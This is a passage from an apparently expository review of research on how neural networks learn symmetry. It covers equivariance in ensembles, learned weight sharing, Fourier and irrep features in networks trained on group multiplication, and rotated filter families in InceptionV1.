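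In another experiment, they started fully connected networks from random symmetric weights, so that for the group of shifts the early layers began as convolutions, and trained them on digits shrunk to 14 by 14 pixels. The weights left the symmetric set for all four groups tested, including the shifts, though they stayed closer to it than without augmentation. They drifted most slowly for the groups that leave the fewest weights free. Shifts combined with quarter turns leave about 0.13 per cent of the weights free, while quarter turns alone leave 25 per cent. A network that starts out convolutional thus does not stay exactly convolutional when the symmetry comes only from the data.

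These distances assume one action of the group on the hidden layers. A network that has drifted could still be equivariant under another action, such as one that also reorders the channels. Ordinary training starts from random weights, which are not symmetric, so the result about staying symmetric applies only with symmetric starting weights, which Nordenfors and colleagues recommend.

### Averages over many networks

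Suppose we train the two-weight network many times, each time drawing the starting values of $a$ and $b$ from the same distribution. By symmetry, runs end near $(1,-1)$ as often as near $(-1,1)$. A network at $(1,-1)$ outputs 7.4 and 0.14 for the two inputs with label $+1$, and a network at $(-1,1)$ outputs 0.14 and 7.4. The average of their outputs is 3.8 for both inputs, so the average is invariant although neither network is. Averaging the weights instead would give $a=b=0$, a network that always outputs 1.

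Practitioners call a set of networks whose outputs they average a deep ensemble. Gerken and Kessel (2024), in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, proved that such averages are equivariant for infinitely wide networks. In this limit, a fixed function $\Theta(x,x')$, the neural tangent kernel, describes how much training on image $x'$ changes the output for image $x$. The average prediction is a weighted sum over the training images,

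$$\bar f(x)=\sum_i\alpha_i\,\Theta(x,x_i).$$

For a fully connected network, transforming both images leaves $\Theta$ unchanged, so $\Theta(gx,x_i)=\Theta(x,g^{-1}x_i)$. With full augmentation and invariant labels, all transformed copies of a training image share the coefficient $\alpha_i$. Replacing $x$ by $gx$ therefore only reorders the terms in the sum, so its value stays the same. This holds at every stage of training and for every input, including images unlike any in the training set. Gerken and Kessel prove this invariance for finite groups and a squared-error loss, and extend the result to equivariance and to convolutional networks.

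*Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (Nordenfors and Flinth, 2024) shows that an ensemble trained on augmented data can be equivariant without infinite width. The augmented loss is a symmetric function of the weights, so training from transformed starting weights gives the transformed trained weights. If the starting weights $A$ and $g\cdot A$ are equally likely, the trained weights $A'$ and $g\cdot A'$ are too, and the asymmetries of the individual networks cancel in the ensemble average. The usual independent Gaussian starting weights meet this condition when the architecture is compatible with the group. The proof covers any compact group, and it also holds for training on small batches with randomly chosen transformations.

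Actual ensembles are finite, so they are only approximately equivariant. Nordenfors and Flinth trained ensembles of 1,000 small convolutional networks on MNIST digits with random quarter turns. For each test image, they counted how many of its four orientations, including the upright one, received the same prediction as the upright one. The count ranges from 1 to 4, and is always 4 for a perfectly invariant ensemble. They also tested the ensembles on greyscale CIFAR-10 photographs, which were not in the training data.

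| Filter shape | Distribution of starting weights | Count for digits | Count for photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| symmetric | symmetric | 3.97 | 3.89 |
| skewed | symmetric | 3.96 | 3.82 |
| skewed | not symmetric | 3.91 | 3.66 |

Violating the conditions made the ensembles only moderately less invariant, especially on the photographs, where the effect was larger. The skewed filters differ from the symmetric ones only in the corners, which may explain why the effect was small. Ensembles whose starting weights had an asymmetric distribution also became more invariant during training, so training may pull the weights towards a symmetric distribution, though Nordenfors and Flinth have no proof of this.

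The theorem also implies that, in a convolutional network that meets its conditions, training is as likely to produce a given first-layer filter as its rotated copy. Across many such networks, each orientation would therefore be equally common, but a single network could still have an edge detector for one angle without the rotated copies. One network can come close to a complete family of shifted copies when it has enough neurons and a task that benefits from detecting the same feature everywhere, as in Ingrosso and Goldt's fully connected network, whose localised filters covered the whole image.

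Misof, Kessel and Gerken (2025), in *Equivariant Neural Tangent Kernels*, identified which equivariant function the average computes. They derived the kernel of a G-CNN with pooling over the group and found that it is the kernel of an ordinary network, averaged over the group:

$$\Theta_{\text{G-CNN}}(x,x')=\frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g\in G}\Theta(x,gx').$$

Training an ordinary network on all transformed copies of $x'$ adds up the same terms. An ensemble of fully connected networks trained on augmented data therefore gives the same average predictions as an ensemble of G-CNNs trained on the original data, in the limit of infinite width and small learning steps and with a squared-error loss. The same holds for ordinary convolutional networks trained on rotated images and G-CNNs with built-in rotations, provided the regions their filters cover have the same rotation symmetry. The two averages agree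 throughout training and on unfamiliar inputs. In experiments on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and tissue images, finite ensembles of the two types agreed more closely as the number of members increased.

This result gives Cohen and Welling's G-CNNs a special status, because ordinary networks trained on symmetric data behave like them on average. But the result is about predictions, and in the infinite-width limit each weight barely moves from its random starting value, so these networks learn no edge detectors for the theory to explain. Most individual networks trained on augmented data are also not equivariant, so they still differ from individual G-CNNs.

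### When the data show only part of the symmetry

Full augmentation requires someone to know the symmetry in advance and apply it to every image. Without it, a learner may see only some objects in every pose, as children see toys from all sides but most furniture only from a few. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) asked whether a network that sees some classes in every pose can recognise other classes in a pose missing from their training images.

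Perin and Deny rotated every MNIST digit to $N$ equally spaced angles and removed the upright images of one digit, such as the upright fives. They then trained a fully connected network, a convolutional network and a vision transformer on the rest. With eight angles, all three networks were nearly as accurate on new images of digits at angles included in training as on the training images, but much less accurate on the missing upright digits. Training for more than 1,000 epochs did not improve accuracy on the missing pose. Using more angles did, as the training images then included fives that were almost upright.

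They explain this with the neural tangent kernel, whose values on symmetric data form a table that repeats along its diagonals, like the covariance table on the ring. Its eigenvectors are harmonics, and the prediction error for a missing image depends only on the eigenvalues. Take two objects, each in two poses, and arrange the four images on a ring so that neighbours show different objects. The label is $+1$ for one object and $-1$ for the other, so the labels form the harmonic $h_2=(1,-1,1,-1)$. Let an image have similarity 1 with itself, $b$ with each image of the other object and $c$ with the other pose of the same object. The eigenvalues are

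$$\lambda_0=1+2b+c,\qquad \lambda_1=\lambda_3=1-c,\qquad \lambda_2=1-2b+c.$$

If we leave out one image and fit the other three exactly, the error in the prediction for the missing image is

$$\text{error}=\frac{1/\lambda_2}{\tfrac14\,(1/\lambda_0+1/\lambda_1+1/\lambda_2+1/\lambda_3)}.$$

The prediction has the wrong sign if the error exceeds 1. Suppose the missing image is more like the other object than like its own second pose, with $b=0.5$ and $c=0.2$. The error is 2.51, and the predicted label is $-1.51$ instead of $+1$. If we swap the two similarities, the error is 0.67 and the prediction is 0.33, which has the right sign.

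In both cases the network has seen the other object in both poses, but it cannot transfer what it learned about that object's symmetry. It can only compare images by their similarity. It therefore handles a missing pose easily when the objects look very different or when the available poses are close together, the two conditions Perin and Deny found. If the architecture has the symmetry built in and pools over it, the two poses are identical under the kernel, so $c=1$. As $c$ approaches 1, the eigenvalue $\lambda_1$ approaches zero and the error vanishes. This explains why equivariant architectures succeed on the same problem.

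Perin and Deny conclude that conventional networks have no mechanism for learning a symmetry that their architecture does not already contain. Their theory assumes a fixed kernel, and the kernel of a real network changes early in training, but their finite networks still followed the theory's predictions on rotated MNIST. Their result is compatible with Gerken and Kessel's, which assumes that the whole training set is symmetric. Removing the upright fives breaks this assumption, because the training set no longer contains every rotated copy of the tilted fives.

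### Equivariance in trained image models

Lenc and Vedaldi's experiments with AlexNet were an early attempt to measure how equivariant a trained network is. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues later examined 410 trained image classifiers in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022), including convolutional networks, vision transformers and Mixers (networks that process image patches with fully connected layers only).

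Their measure is the rate at which a network's output changes when the image starts to move. If $x_t$ is the image $x$ shifted by a small distance $t$, the Lie derivative of a classifier $f$ is

$$\mathcal L f(x)=\lim_{t\to0}\frac{f(x_t)-f(x)}{t}.$$

The derivative is zero for a perfectly invariant classifier. The features in hidden layers should move with the image, so one shifts them back by $t$ before comparing. Gruver and colleagues average the squared size of the derivative over many images and divide by the number of outputs. The same definition works for rotations and shears.

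Gruver and colleagues found that models with higher accuracy on ImageNet had a smaller equivariance error. At equal accuracy, convolutional networks did not differ significantly from the other types of model, although only convolutional networks share weights across all positions. After training, some transformers were more equivariant to shifts than convolutional networks were. Two other measures, which used shifts of up to 10 pixels, showed similar trends.

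One reason is that convolutional networks are less symmetric than their design suggests. The exact equivariance we calculated on the ring was for shifts by whole pixels. Shifts by a fraction of a pixel can cause errors through aliasing, in which a fast wave looks like a slow one because there are too few pixels to tell them apart. On the ring of four pixels, a wave that goes round three times has the same pixel values as one that goes round once in the opposite direction. If the fast wave moves half a pixel to the right, the slow wave appears to move one and a half pixels to the left. A whole-pixel shift causes no error, because moving three pixels to the left on a ring of four is the same as moving one to the right.

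The ReLU creates high spatial frequencies from low ones, so it can cause aliasing even though it preserves whole-pixel shifts exactly. Gruver and colleagues divided the total error among the layers and found that in convolutional networks much of it came from nonlinear functions and layers that reduce the resolution. In transformers and Mixers, the largest source was the first step of cutting the image into patches.

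Training also had a large effect. Blur-Pool, which smooths feature maps before reducing their resolution, lowered the error of a ResNet-50, but larger models, more training data and newer training methods reduced error more. An improved training recipe for ResNeXt-50, a similar network, reduced the error by about as much as Blur-Pool, although key parts of it have no obvious connection with shifts, such as Mixup, which blends pairs of images, and CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image into another.

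This evidence compares finished models, so it does not establish that equivariance makes a model accurate. Better training may improve both equivariance and accuracy. In all types of models, the learned equivariance was also weaker on less familiar images, with lower equivariance on test images than on training images and the lowest on medical images.

Gruver and colleagues also took a vision transformer pretrained to fill in hidden parts of images and trained it on rotated MNIST digits for 100 epochs. Its error was 1.14 per cent, compared with 2.28 per cent for Cohen and Welling's G-CNN and 0.68 per cent for the best equivariant architecture in the comparison. A large pretrained model can therefore learn rotations well when every class appears at every angle, whereas Perin and Deny's networks failed when one class lacked one angle.

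The measurements so far mainly concern network outputs. Motyka (2022), in *Learned equivariance in Convolutional Neural Networks*, a master's thesis at Delft, also studied hidden layers and distinguished two kinds of equivariance. In channel equivariance, each feature map transforms along with the image, as it does when rotation leaves the filter unchanged. In layer equivariance, one channel's feature map matches another's after the transformation, as it does when the layer contains rotated copies of a filter. Motyka measured layer equivariance by comparing each channel with all the others and keeping the best match. Of these measures, this score comes closest to testing for filter families, though with hundreds of channels some matches will look good by chance.

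Earlier work often compared feature maps by cosine similarity, which is high for any two maps with large positive averages. For a ResNet-44 trained on CIFAR-10, the cosine scores for quarter turns had a correlation of 0.63 with activation size, compared with 0.11 for scores based on correlation. Motyka therefore compared maps by correlation. He checked the method on networks with hand-made filters, some rotationally symmetric and others rotated copies of one another, and it gave perfect scores for both.

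Motyka found that training objectives that reward invariance or equivariance did not make the early and middle layers more equivariant. Random crops and CutMix made the features more equivariant to shifts, but some other augmentations had no clear effect. Across large models, accuracy was correlated mainly with the equivariance of the final layer. Smaller models learned features that were more equivariant to shifts. Gruver and colleagues found larger models more equivariant, but they compared the models' outputs, while Motyka compared features inside the network. A large network's outputs can be stable while its individual features change irregularly, as in the networks of Bökman and Kahl that are invariant only from end to end.

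### Learning the sharing pattern

Another approach is to train the sharing pattern itself. A convolutional layer on the ring has one filter $w$, and each row of its weight table is $P_g w$, where $P_g$ is the matrix that shifts the four entries by $g$. Each $P_g$ is a permutation matrix, with a single 1 in every row and column and zeros elsewhere. Van der Linden, García-Castellanos and colleagues (2024) learn these matrices together with the filters in *Learning symmetries via weight-sharing with doubly stochastic tensors*.

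Gradient descent cannot jump from one permutation to another, so they used matrices of non-negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1. Such a matrix is an average of permutations. For two positions, an example is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.9&0.1\\0.1&0.9\end{pmatrix},$$

which is 90 per cent "leave in place" and 10 per cent "swap". To keep the matrices in this form, the method starts from positive numbers and repeatedly rescales the rows and columns until both add up to 1. Nothing requires the matrices to form a group.

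When van der Linden and colleagues trained such a network on rotated MNIST, the matrices in the first layer came to resemble quarter turns, and the filters appeared as rotated copies. The network could hold four versions of each filter, although the digits were rotated by arbitrary angles. They also ran tests on digits of varying size and photographs from CIFAR-10.

| Network | Rotated digits (%) | Rescaled digits (%) | CIFAR-10 (%) |
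|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary convolution | 98.48 | 99.30 | 76.29 to 78.83 |
| G-CNN with quarter turns | 98.96 | 97.50 | 76.72 |
| learned sharing | 97.56 to 98.04 | 99.24 to 99.27 | 76.80 to 78.80 |

The table gives accuracies, with ranges for different settings or sizes. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary networks had at least as many weights as the G-CNN. Sharing weights across quarter turns lowered accuracy on rescaled digits, where quarter turns were the wrong symmetry, and learned sharing avoided this loss. On rotated digits, learned sharing did slightly worse than ordinary convolution, even though it had found approximately the right pattern. On CIFAR-10, its best result, with 2.1 million weights, nearly equalled that of an ordinary network with 6.5 million.

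Van der Linden and colleagues built in the sharing across positions, so these experiments do not show that training can discover convolution. Their networks learned only which transformed copies of a small filter to add. Learning the sharing pattern for whole images would require very large matrices, because the matrices grow quadratically with the number of positions a filter covers. In later layers, the learned matrices were sometimes nearly identical, so these layers had few distinct copies.

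Earlier methods tried to learn more of the weight-sharing pattern. Zhou, Knowles and Finn used an unrestricted matrix to distribute a small set of weights over a layer, and proved that for any finite group some such matrix gives the group convolution. They needed a second level of training, across many tasks, to find it. *Equivariance Discovery by Learned Parameter-Sharing* also used two nested rounds of optimisation, and recovered suitable patterns in simple cases but was difficult to extend to larger inputs. So a sharing pattern can emerge from symmetric data, but these networks had a separate, built-in mechanism for sharing weights, which an ordinary fully connected network lacks.

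## Does training find Fourier features when the symmetry is exact?

Photographs are only roughly symmetric, so if an image network lacks harmonics, we cannot tell whether the theory is wrong or the symmetry is too weak. Small networks that learn to multiply the elements of a group give a cleaner test. Given two elements $a$ and $b$, the network must output their product $ab$. For the shifts of a ring of $n$ pixels, this task is addition modulo $n$, which keeps only the remainder after division by $n$. On a ring of seven pixels, a shift by 5 followed by a shift by 4 equals a shift by 2, because $5+4=9$ and 9 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 7.

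The symmetry here is known, and it is exact because replacing $a$ by $ga$ always changes the correct answer from $ab$ to $gab$. However, these networks are not convolutional and receive no images. Studying them can test whether symmetry leads to harmonics, but it cannot explain the shape of image filters.

The network usually receives each group element as a one-hot vector, a list with a 1 in that element's place and 0 everywhere else. A neuron therefore has one weight per group element for each of its two inputs, and we can treat these weights as a function on the group. One-hot inputs are much like the spots on the ring of four pixels, from which a method that maximises kurtosis learns a filter with a single nonzero weight. If a network learns waves from such inputs, the waves must come from the task.

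### Adding numbers with waves

Waves can add numbers because of a trigonometric identity. For a frequency $k$, let $\omega=2\pi k/7$. Then

$$2\cos(\omega a)\cos(\omega b)=\cos(\omega(a+b))+\cos(\omega(a-b)),$$

so multiplying two waves produces a wave of the sum $a+b$. A neuron that squares the total of its inputs computes such a product, since $(x+y)^2$ contains $2xy$. The output weights then compare the result with each possible answer $c$ and ideally give it the score $\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, which is 1 for the right answer and lower for all others. For $5+4$ modulo 7 the scores are:

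| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $k=1$ | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| $k=2$ | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| $k=3$ | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
| total | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

With one frequency, the right answer scores only slightly higher than the next-best answers. With all three, the waves add up at the right answer and cancel everywhere else.

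Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found this method in small transformers trained on modular addition. The networks used Fourier transforms and trigonometric identities to turn addition into rotation around a circle, and removing Fourier components from the networks confirmed this account. The networks learned to use these waves without anyone building them in. They could also fit the training data without the waves, and at first did so by memorising the examples. They answered new questions correctly only much later, a delay known as grokking. Nanda and colleagues found that the wave-based mechanism had been growing gradually in the meantime.

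Squaring also produces terms that have nothing to do with the answer. Many neurons together can cancel these if their waves start at different points. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, worked this out for commutative groups with an odd number of elements. Suppose a neuron has the input weights $\cos(\omega a+\phi)$ and $\cos(\omega b+\phi)$ and the output weights $\cos(\omega c+2\phi)$. Averaged over neurons with evenly spread offsets $\phi$, the score for $c$ is

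$$\tfrac12\cos(\omega(a+b-c))+\tfrac14\cos(\omega(2a-c))+\tfrac14\cos(\omega(2b-c)).$$

The last two terms create false peaks at $2a$ and $2b$. For $5+4$ with all three frequencies, the right answer, 2, scores 1.25, the false peaks at 3 and 1 score 0.375, and every other number scores −0.5, so the network still answers correctly. When He and colleagues trained 1,024 neurons on a commutative group of 15 elements, each neuron ended up with a single frequency, and its output offset equalled the sum of its two input offsets. Both frequencies and offsets were spread evenly over the neurons.

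### How many frequencies a network uses

*Harmonics of Learning* shows in a corollary that a network that is both invariant and orthogonal contains every harmonic exactly once. Networks trained on modular addition often use only a few harmonics. A single harmonic is enough in principle, but modulo 113 it would give the closest wrong answer a score of 0.9985, compared with 1 for the right answer.

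McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, calculated how quickly more frequencies help. Suppose a network adds up the waves of $m$ frequencies chosen at random. With probability at least $\rho$, the right answer beats all others by more than $\delta m$ if

$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}.$$

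For $n=113$, four frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.4. For a modulus ten times as large, six frequencies give at least an even chance of a lead above 0.6. The number of frequencies needed grows only with the logarithm of $n$. McCracken and colleagues found the same growth in trained networks, where single-frequency solutions were rare.

The network's design also affects how many frequencies it learns. Networks with one hidden layer and one-hot inputs learn all of them (56 for $n=113$, counting a wave and its reverse as one). Networks with another hidden layer, or with trainable vectors in place of the one-hot inputs, learn far fewer. Networks can also use the same waves differently. Some add two angles on a circle, while others average the two points at those angles, which gives a point in the direction halfway between them or in the opposite direction. Earlier researchers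 named these methods the clock and the pizza, and one network can use both.

Multiplication modulo a prime is a sharper test of whether the group determines the waves. Researchers had looked for ordinary waves in networks trained on this task and found a mixture of all frequencies. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the mixture to the wrong choice of harmonics. The nonzero numbers modulo 7 form a group under multiplication, and the powers of 3 run through all of them in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. To multiply 2 by 6, which are $3^2$ and $3^3$, we add the exponents to get $3^5$, which is 5 modulo 7. When written in the harmonics of this group, which are waves along the reordered list, the network's input weights are sparse and its neurons cluster cleanly by frequency. The waves follow the task's group rather than the usual order of the numbers, as the symmetry account predicts.

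### Groups in which order matters

When the order of multiplication matters, some irreps are matrices, and a single wave can no longer represent the group. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed a method that works for any finite group. The network converts $a$ and $b$ into the matrices $\rho(a)$ and $\rho(b)$ of an irrep, multiplies them to get $\rho(ab)$, and gives each possible answer $c$ the score $\operatorname{tr}\rho(abc^{-1})$. The trace, tr, is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. It is largest for the identity matrix, which $\rho(abc^{-1})$ equals when $c=ab$. For the two-dimensional irrep of the eight shifts and reflections of the ring, the right answer scores 2, one wrong answer scores −2 and the other six score 0. For addition modulo $n$, the trace is $2\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$, twice the earlier wave.

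Their main experiment used the 120 permutations of five objects, a group called $S_5$. Apart from the trivial irrep, which is 1 everywhere, it has one irrep of dimension 1 (the sign, which is $1$ for an even number of swaps and $-1$ for an odd number), two of dimension 4, two of dimension 5 and one of dimension 6. A network with one hidden layer of 128 ReLU neurons used only two of these, the sign and a four-dimensional irrep called the standard irrep. The input weights could have varied in 120 independent directions but varied in only 17, one for the sign and $4^2=16$ for the standard irrep. Of the neurons, 119 belonged to the standard irrep, 7 to the sign, and 2 were always off.

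The method's predicted scores for these two irreps explained 84.8 per cent of the variance of the network's outputs. Replacing the outputs with these predictions reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the remaining 15 per cent of the variance was not helping. Removing the part of the hidden activity that represented the product in the standard irrep raised the loss from $2.4\times10^{-6}$ to 7.55, which is worse than the loss of about 4.8 from random guessing.

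Chughtai and colleagues then trained two architectures on seven groups, with four random starts each, and found irreps in every network, but which irreps a network learned varied between starts. Over 50 random starts on $S_5$, most networks learned two irreps and some learned more. The sign and standard irreps were the most common. The other four-dimensional irrep and the five-dimensional ones appeared less often, and the six-dimensional one never appeared. Networks usually learned the sign irrep first, but they did not learn the rest in strict order of dimension. Transformers had more weights than the simpler networks but learned fewer irreps.

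Chughtai and colleagues call this weak universality, meaning that the networks learn features from the same family, but which ones each network learns is partly random. They rejected strong universality, the idea that similarly trained networks all learn the same features. Someone who knows the group could therefore list the features a network might learn, but not predict which of them it will learn. Even in a task with perfect symmetry, this result falls short of the strong claim in Sanborn's talk.

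### Irreps or cosets?

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment on $S_5$ and concluded instead that the networks multiply using neurons that sort permutations into cosets. For example, with five cards in a row, all permutations that move the fifth card to the same place form a coset.

Suppose we want to know whether two permutations in succession move the card in place 5 to place 1. The first moves it to some place $j$, and the second moves the card in some place $j'$ to place 1, so the answer is yes exactly when $j=j'$. In their example, a neuron receives $-4,-2,0,2$ or $4$ from the first permutation, for $j=1$ to $5$, and $4,2,0,-2$ or $-4$ from the second, for $j'=1$ to $5$. The total is zero only if the two places match. The ReLU also turns negative totals into zero, so a second neuron with the opposite signs has to detect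 those mismatches. With one such test for every pair of places, the network can identify the whole permutation.

Across 128 networks trained on $S_5$ and 100 trained on the permutations of six objects, the vast majority of neurons received nearly the same value from all members of a coset. Deleting the other neurons left accuracy unchanged in 126 of the 128 $S_5$ networks. Stander and colleagues also ran interventions whose results only the coset account predicts. Reversing the signs of both sets of neuron inputs left accuracy at 100 per cent, while reversing one set reduced it to zero. Replacing the ReLU with the absolute value, which is zero only if the neuron's total input is zero, kept accuracy at 100 per cent and lowered the loss. They found no sign that the networks multiplied matrices, except in the one-dimensional case.

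The weights are compatible with both accounts. A function that depends only on where one card goes is the sum of a constant and a function in the standard irrep. The five values $-4,-2,0,2,4$ add up to zero, so the constant is zero and the neuron's weights lie entirely in the standard irrep. Chughtai and colleagues could therefore find irreps in weights that are also constant on cosets. The remaining dispute was about the network's calculation.

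Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found a structure that brings the two readings closer. In the four-dimensional space of the standard irrep, there are five evenly spaced vectors, one per card, and the matrices $\rho(x)$ only permute them. The weights that a neuron applies to the first input $x$ have the form

$$w(x)=b^{\mathsf T}\rho(x)\,a,$$

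where $b$ is one of the five vectors and $a$ is a fixed vector shared by a whole group of neurons. Because the formula uses the entries of $\rho(x)$, the weights lie in one irrep. Because $\rho(x)$ turns $b$ into one of only five vectors, the weights take at most five values and are constant on cosets.

The weights on the second input have the same form, with another vector $b'$ from the set, and each of the 25 pairs has a neuron. The combined output is equivariant in each input separately. Training on this task therefore produced approximately equivariant networks, although the architecture did not require it.

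To check the explanation, Wu and colleagues turned it into a program that calculates a lower bound on a network's accuracy from its weights. For 45 per cent of their $S_5$ networks, the bound was at least 95 per cent, and computing it was three times faster than testing every pair of inputs. The earlier explanations alone gave no useful bound. For the other networks, the new explanation may be incomplete.

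McCracken and colleagues extended the coset interpretation to modular addition. A prime modulus has no useful cosets, but a wave can pick out a similar set of numbers. For example, a wave of frequency 2 modulo 7 gives the numbers 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 the weights 1, 0.62, −0.22, −0.90, −0.90, −0.22 and 0.62. Arranged in a circle in this order, the numbers have weights that form a single slow wave. A ReLU neuron with these weights responds to 3, 0 and 4, which are neighbours on that circle. McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset and argue that it describes both the clock and the pizza algorithms.

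### Why training settles on one harmonic

The theorem of Marchetti and colleagues covers only finished networks. Several recent papers instead follow the weights from their random starting values.

Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues (2025), in *Alternating Gradient Flows*, studied two-layer networks that start with very small weights. At first all neurons are dormant: their weights are too small to affect the output. A dormant neuron's weights can still change direction, and they turn towards whatever correlates best with the remaining error, a correlation the researchers call the neuron's utility. Eventually one neuron grows rapidly, the loss drops, and the active neurons adjust to one another. The remaining dormant neurons then begin to turn towards the new error and the process repeats, so the loss falls in steps.

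For addition modulo $n$, number $a$ enters the network as a fixed pattern $x$ shifted by $a$ places. A neuron with squared activation, input weights $u$ and $v$ and output weights $w$ has the initial utility

$$\mathcal U=\frac{2}{n^3}\sum_{k\neq0}|\hat x_k|^2\,\hat x_k\,\hat u_k\,\hat v_k\,\overline{\hat w_k}.$$

Each term multiplies three of the neuron's coefficients at the same frequency, which is why neurons specialise. Suppose two frequencies are equally strong in $x$. If a neuron divides the squared length of each weight vector equally between them, each coefficient shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{1/2}\approx0.71$ and the product of three by a factor of 0.35. The two frequencies together give only 71 per cent of the utility of a neuron that uses one. Kunin and colleagues proved that the utility's only local maxima are single waves at the strongest frequency of $x$.

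The best possible utility at a frequency is proportional to $|\hat x_k|^3$, so the network learns strong frequencies first. In an experiment with $n=20$, the pattern $x$ consisted of three waves with coefficients 10, 5 and 2.5, so the strongest initially had eight times the utility of the next. An 18-neuron network learned the waves in that order. The predicted loss is 6.56 at the start, then 1.56, 0.31 and zero after each successive wave is learned. The statistics of the encoding therefore determine the order in which the network learns the candidate features given by the group.

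These results assume a square activation, training on all pairs of numbers at once, and vanishingly small initial weights. The analysis of modular addition also assumes that several neurons with the same frequency become active together. Kunin and colleagues have proved only for a simpler type of network that their step-by-step description matches gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent as the learning steps shrink.

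With one-hot inputs, all frequencies are equally strong, so the encoding favours none of them. He and colleagues showed that the random starting weights then determine which frequency each neuron learns. They proved that, for any finite group, each neuron converges with probability one to a single nontrivial irrep (together with its complex conjugate). For commutative groups of odd order, if the waves are already aligned, the neuron learns the frequency with the largest starting coefficient, and that frequency's lead over the others grows exponentially. Each nontrivial frequency is equally likely to be learned, so a very wide network contains them all in equal numbers.

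For matrix-valued irreps, He and colleagues also proved that the matrix of Fourier coefficients shrinks to rank one, meaning it is a column vector times a row vector. For weights in the standard irrep of $S_5$, this reduces the free numbers from 16 to seven. The weights then have the form $b^{\mathsf T}\rho(x)a$, which Wu and colleagues found in networks with ReLUs. The theorem does not explain why $b$ should come from a set of vectors that the group permutes.

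He and colleagues also use a squared activation, and they train on the complete multiplication table. They fix the length of each weight vector and first train only the directions, with outputs so small that all answers remain almost equally probable. In this regime they replace the loss with a simpler approximation. Their theorem describes the limit of infinite training time under the approximate loss, but they prove that the weights follow nearly the same path under both losses only over a fixed time. In their experiments on a non-commutative group with 21 elements, the networks trained on the true loss did develop single irreps and rank-one coefficients, and reached perfect accuracy.

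### Small irreps or large ones?

The theories differ on which irreps training favours. Marchetti and colleagues, in *Sequential Group Composition*, extended the analysis of dormant neurons to products of $k$ elements of any finite group. For one-hot inputs and real irreps, the irrep with the highest value of

$$\frac{1}{d^{(k-1)/2}}$$

comes first, where $d$ is its dimension. On $S_5$ with two factors, this is 1 for the sign, 0.5 for the four-dimensional irreps and 0.41 for the six-dimensional one. With five factors, the values are 1, 0.06 and 0.03. They conclude that networks learn irreps from low to high dimension, a form of strong universality, and that Chughtai and colleagues could hardly see this pattern because they multiplied only two elements.

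He and colleagues found the opposite tendency when they counted neurons. In a network trained on the permutations of four objects, more neurons ended up in the higher-dimensional irreps. These irreps start with an advantage because random initial weights have more of their squared length in them. For $S_5$, the permutations of five objects, the average share is 30 per cent in the six-dimensional irrep, 13 per cent in each four-dimensional irrep and less than 1 per cent in the sign irrep.

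Both effects can occur in one network, because the order in which it learns irreps is separate from the number of neurons it uses for each. In the main experiment of Chughtai and colleagues, the network learned the sign irrep after about 250 passes through the data and the standard irrep after about 50,000, yet it used 119 neurons for the standard irrep and only 7 for the sign irrep. However, none of their 50 networks learned the six-dimensional irrep, which should have had the greatest head start. Those networks had ReLUs and were trained on only part of the multiplication table, with a penalty on large weights, and neither theory covers that combination.

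## Do the filters of trained image networks match the predictions?

Photographs are only approximately symmetric, so image networks trained on them may not learn the harmonics that emerged in the group-multiplication networks. If a network and its layers respect a symmetry, each layer should contain transformed versions of each of its filters. If the theorem of Marchetti and colleagues applies, the filters should be harmonics, whereas the statistical account predicts localised edges.

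### Families of neurons in InceptionV1

*Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) searched InceptionV1, a 2014 network trained on ImageNet, for neurons that are transformed copies of one another. Here "neuron" means one channel, because a convolutional layer repeats every neuron at all positions.

One clear family is a set of ten curve detectors, each responding to arcs at one orientation. One can check that they detect the same feature by rotating images that activate one detector and seeing whether the others respond as expected. In group terms, rotating the image around a point approximately reorders the ten responses at that point. Line detectors also come in rotated copies, as do high-low frequency detectors, which respond to fine detail on one side and coarse detail on the other.

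A line looks the same after half a turn, so line detectors only need to cover 180 degrees. Some detectors of hatched textures repeat after 90 degrees. Colour contrast detectors vary in both hue and orientation, and respond to one hue on one side and the opposite hue on the other. Turning such a detector by 180 degrees has the same effect as moving its hues halfway round the colour wheel, so eight hues and eight orientations would give 64 combinations but only 32 different detectors. These families have the structure of the quotient spaces in Kondor and Trivedi's theorem, where several group elements correspond to one neuron.

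The filters in other families differ in scale or hue. InceptionV1 has circle detectors of many sizes, with small ones in early layers and large ones in later layers. Detectors for one colour surrounded by its opposite exist in several hues, up to the seventh or eighth layer. In the middle layers, rotated copies become less common and left-right pairs, such as detectors for left-facing and right-facing dog snouts, become frequent.

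This change with depth matches the symmetries of photographs. Edges and curves occur at all angles, while dogs usually stand upright and can face either way. The statistical account can also explain the families, because a set of filters must cover edges at every angle to represent photographs well.

### Weights that rotate with the feature

If the neurons in two successive layers form families, the weights between them should follow a rule. Let $a$ be a neuron in one layer, $b$ a neuron in the next, and $T$ a transformation that carries each neuron to another member of its family. Then

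$$W_{a\to b}=W_{T(a)\to T(b)}.$$

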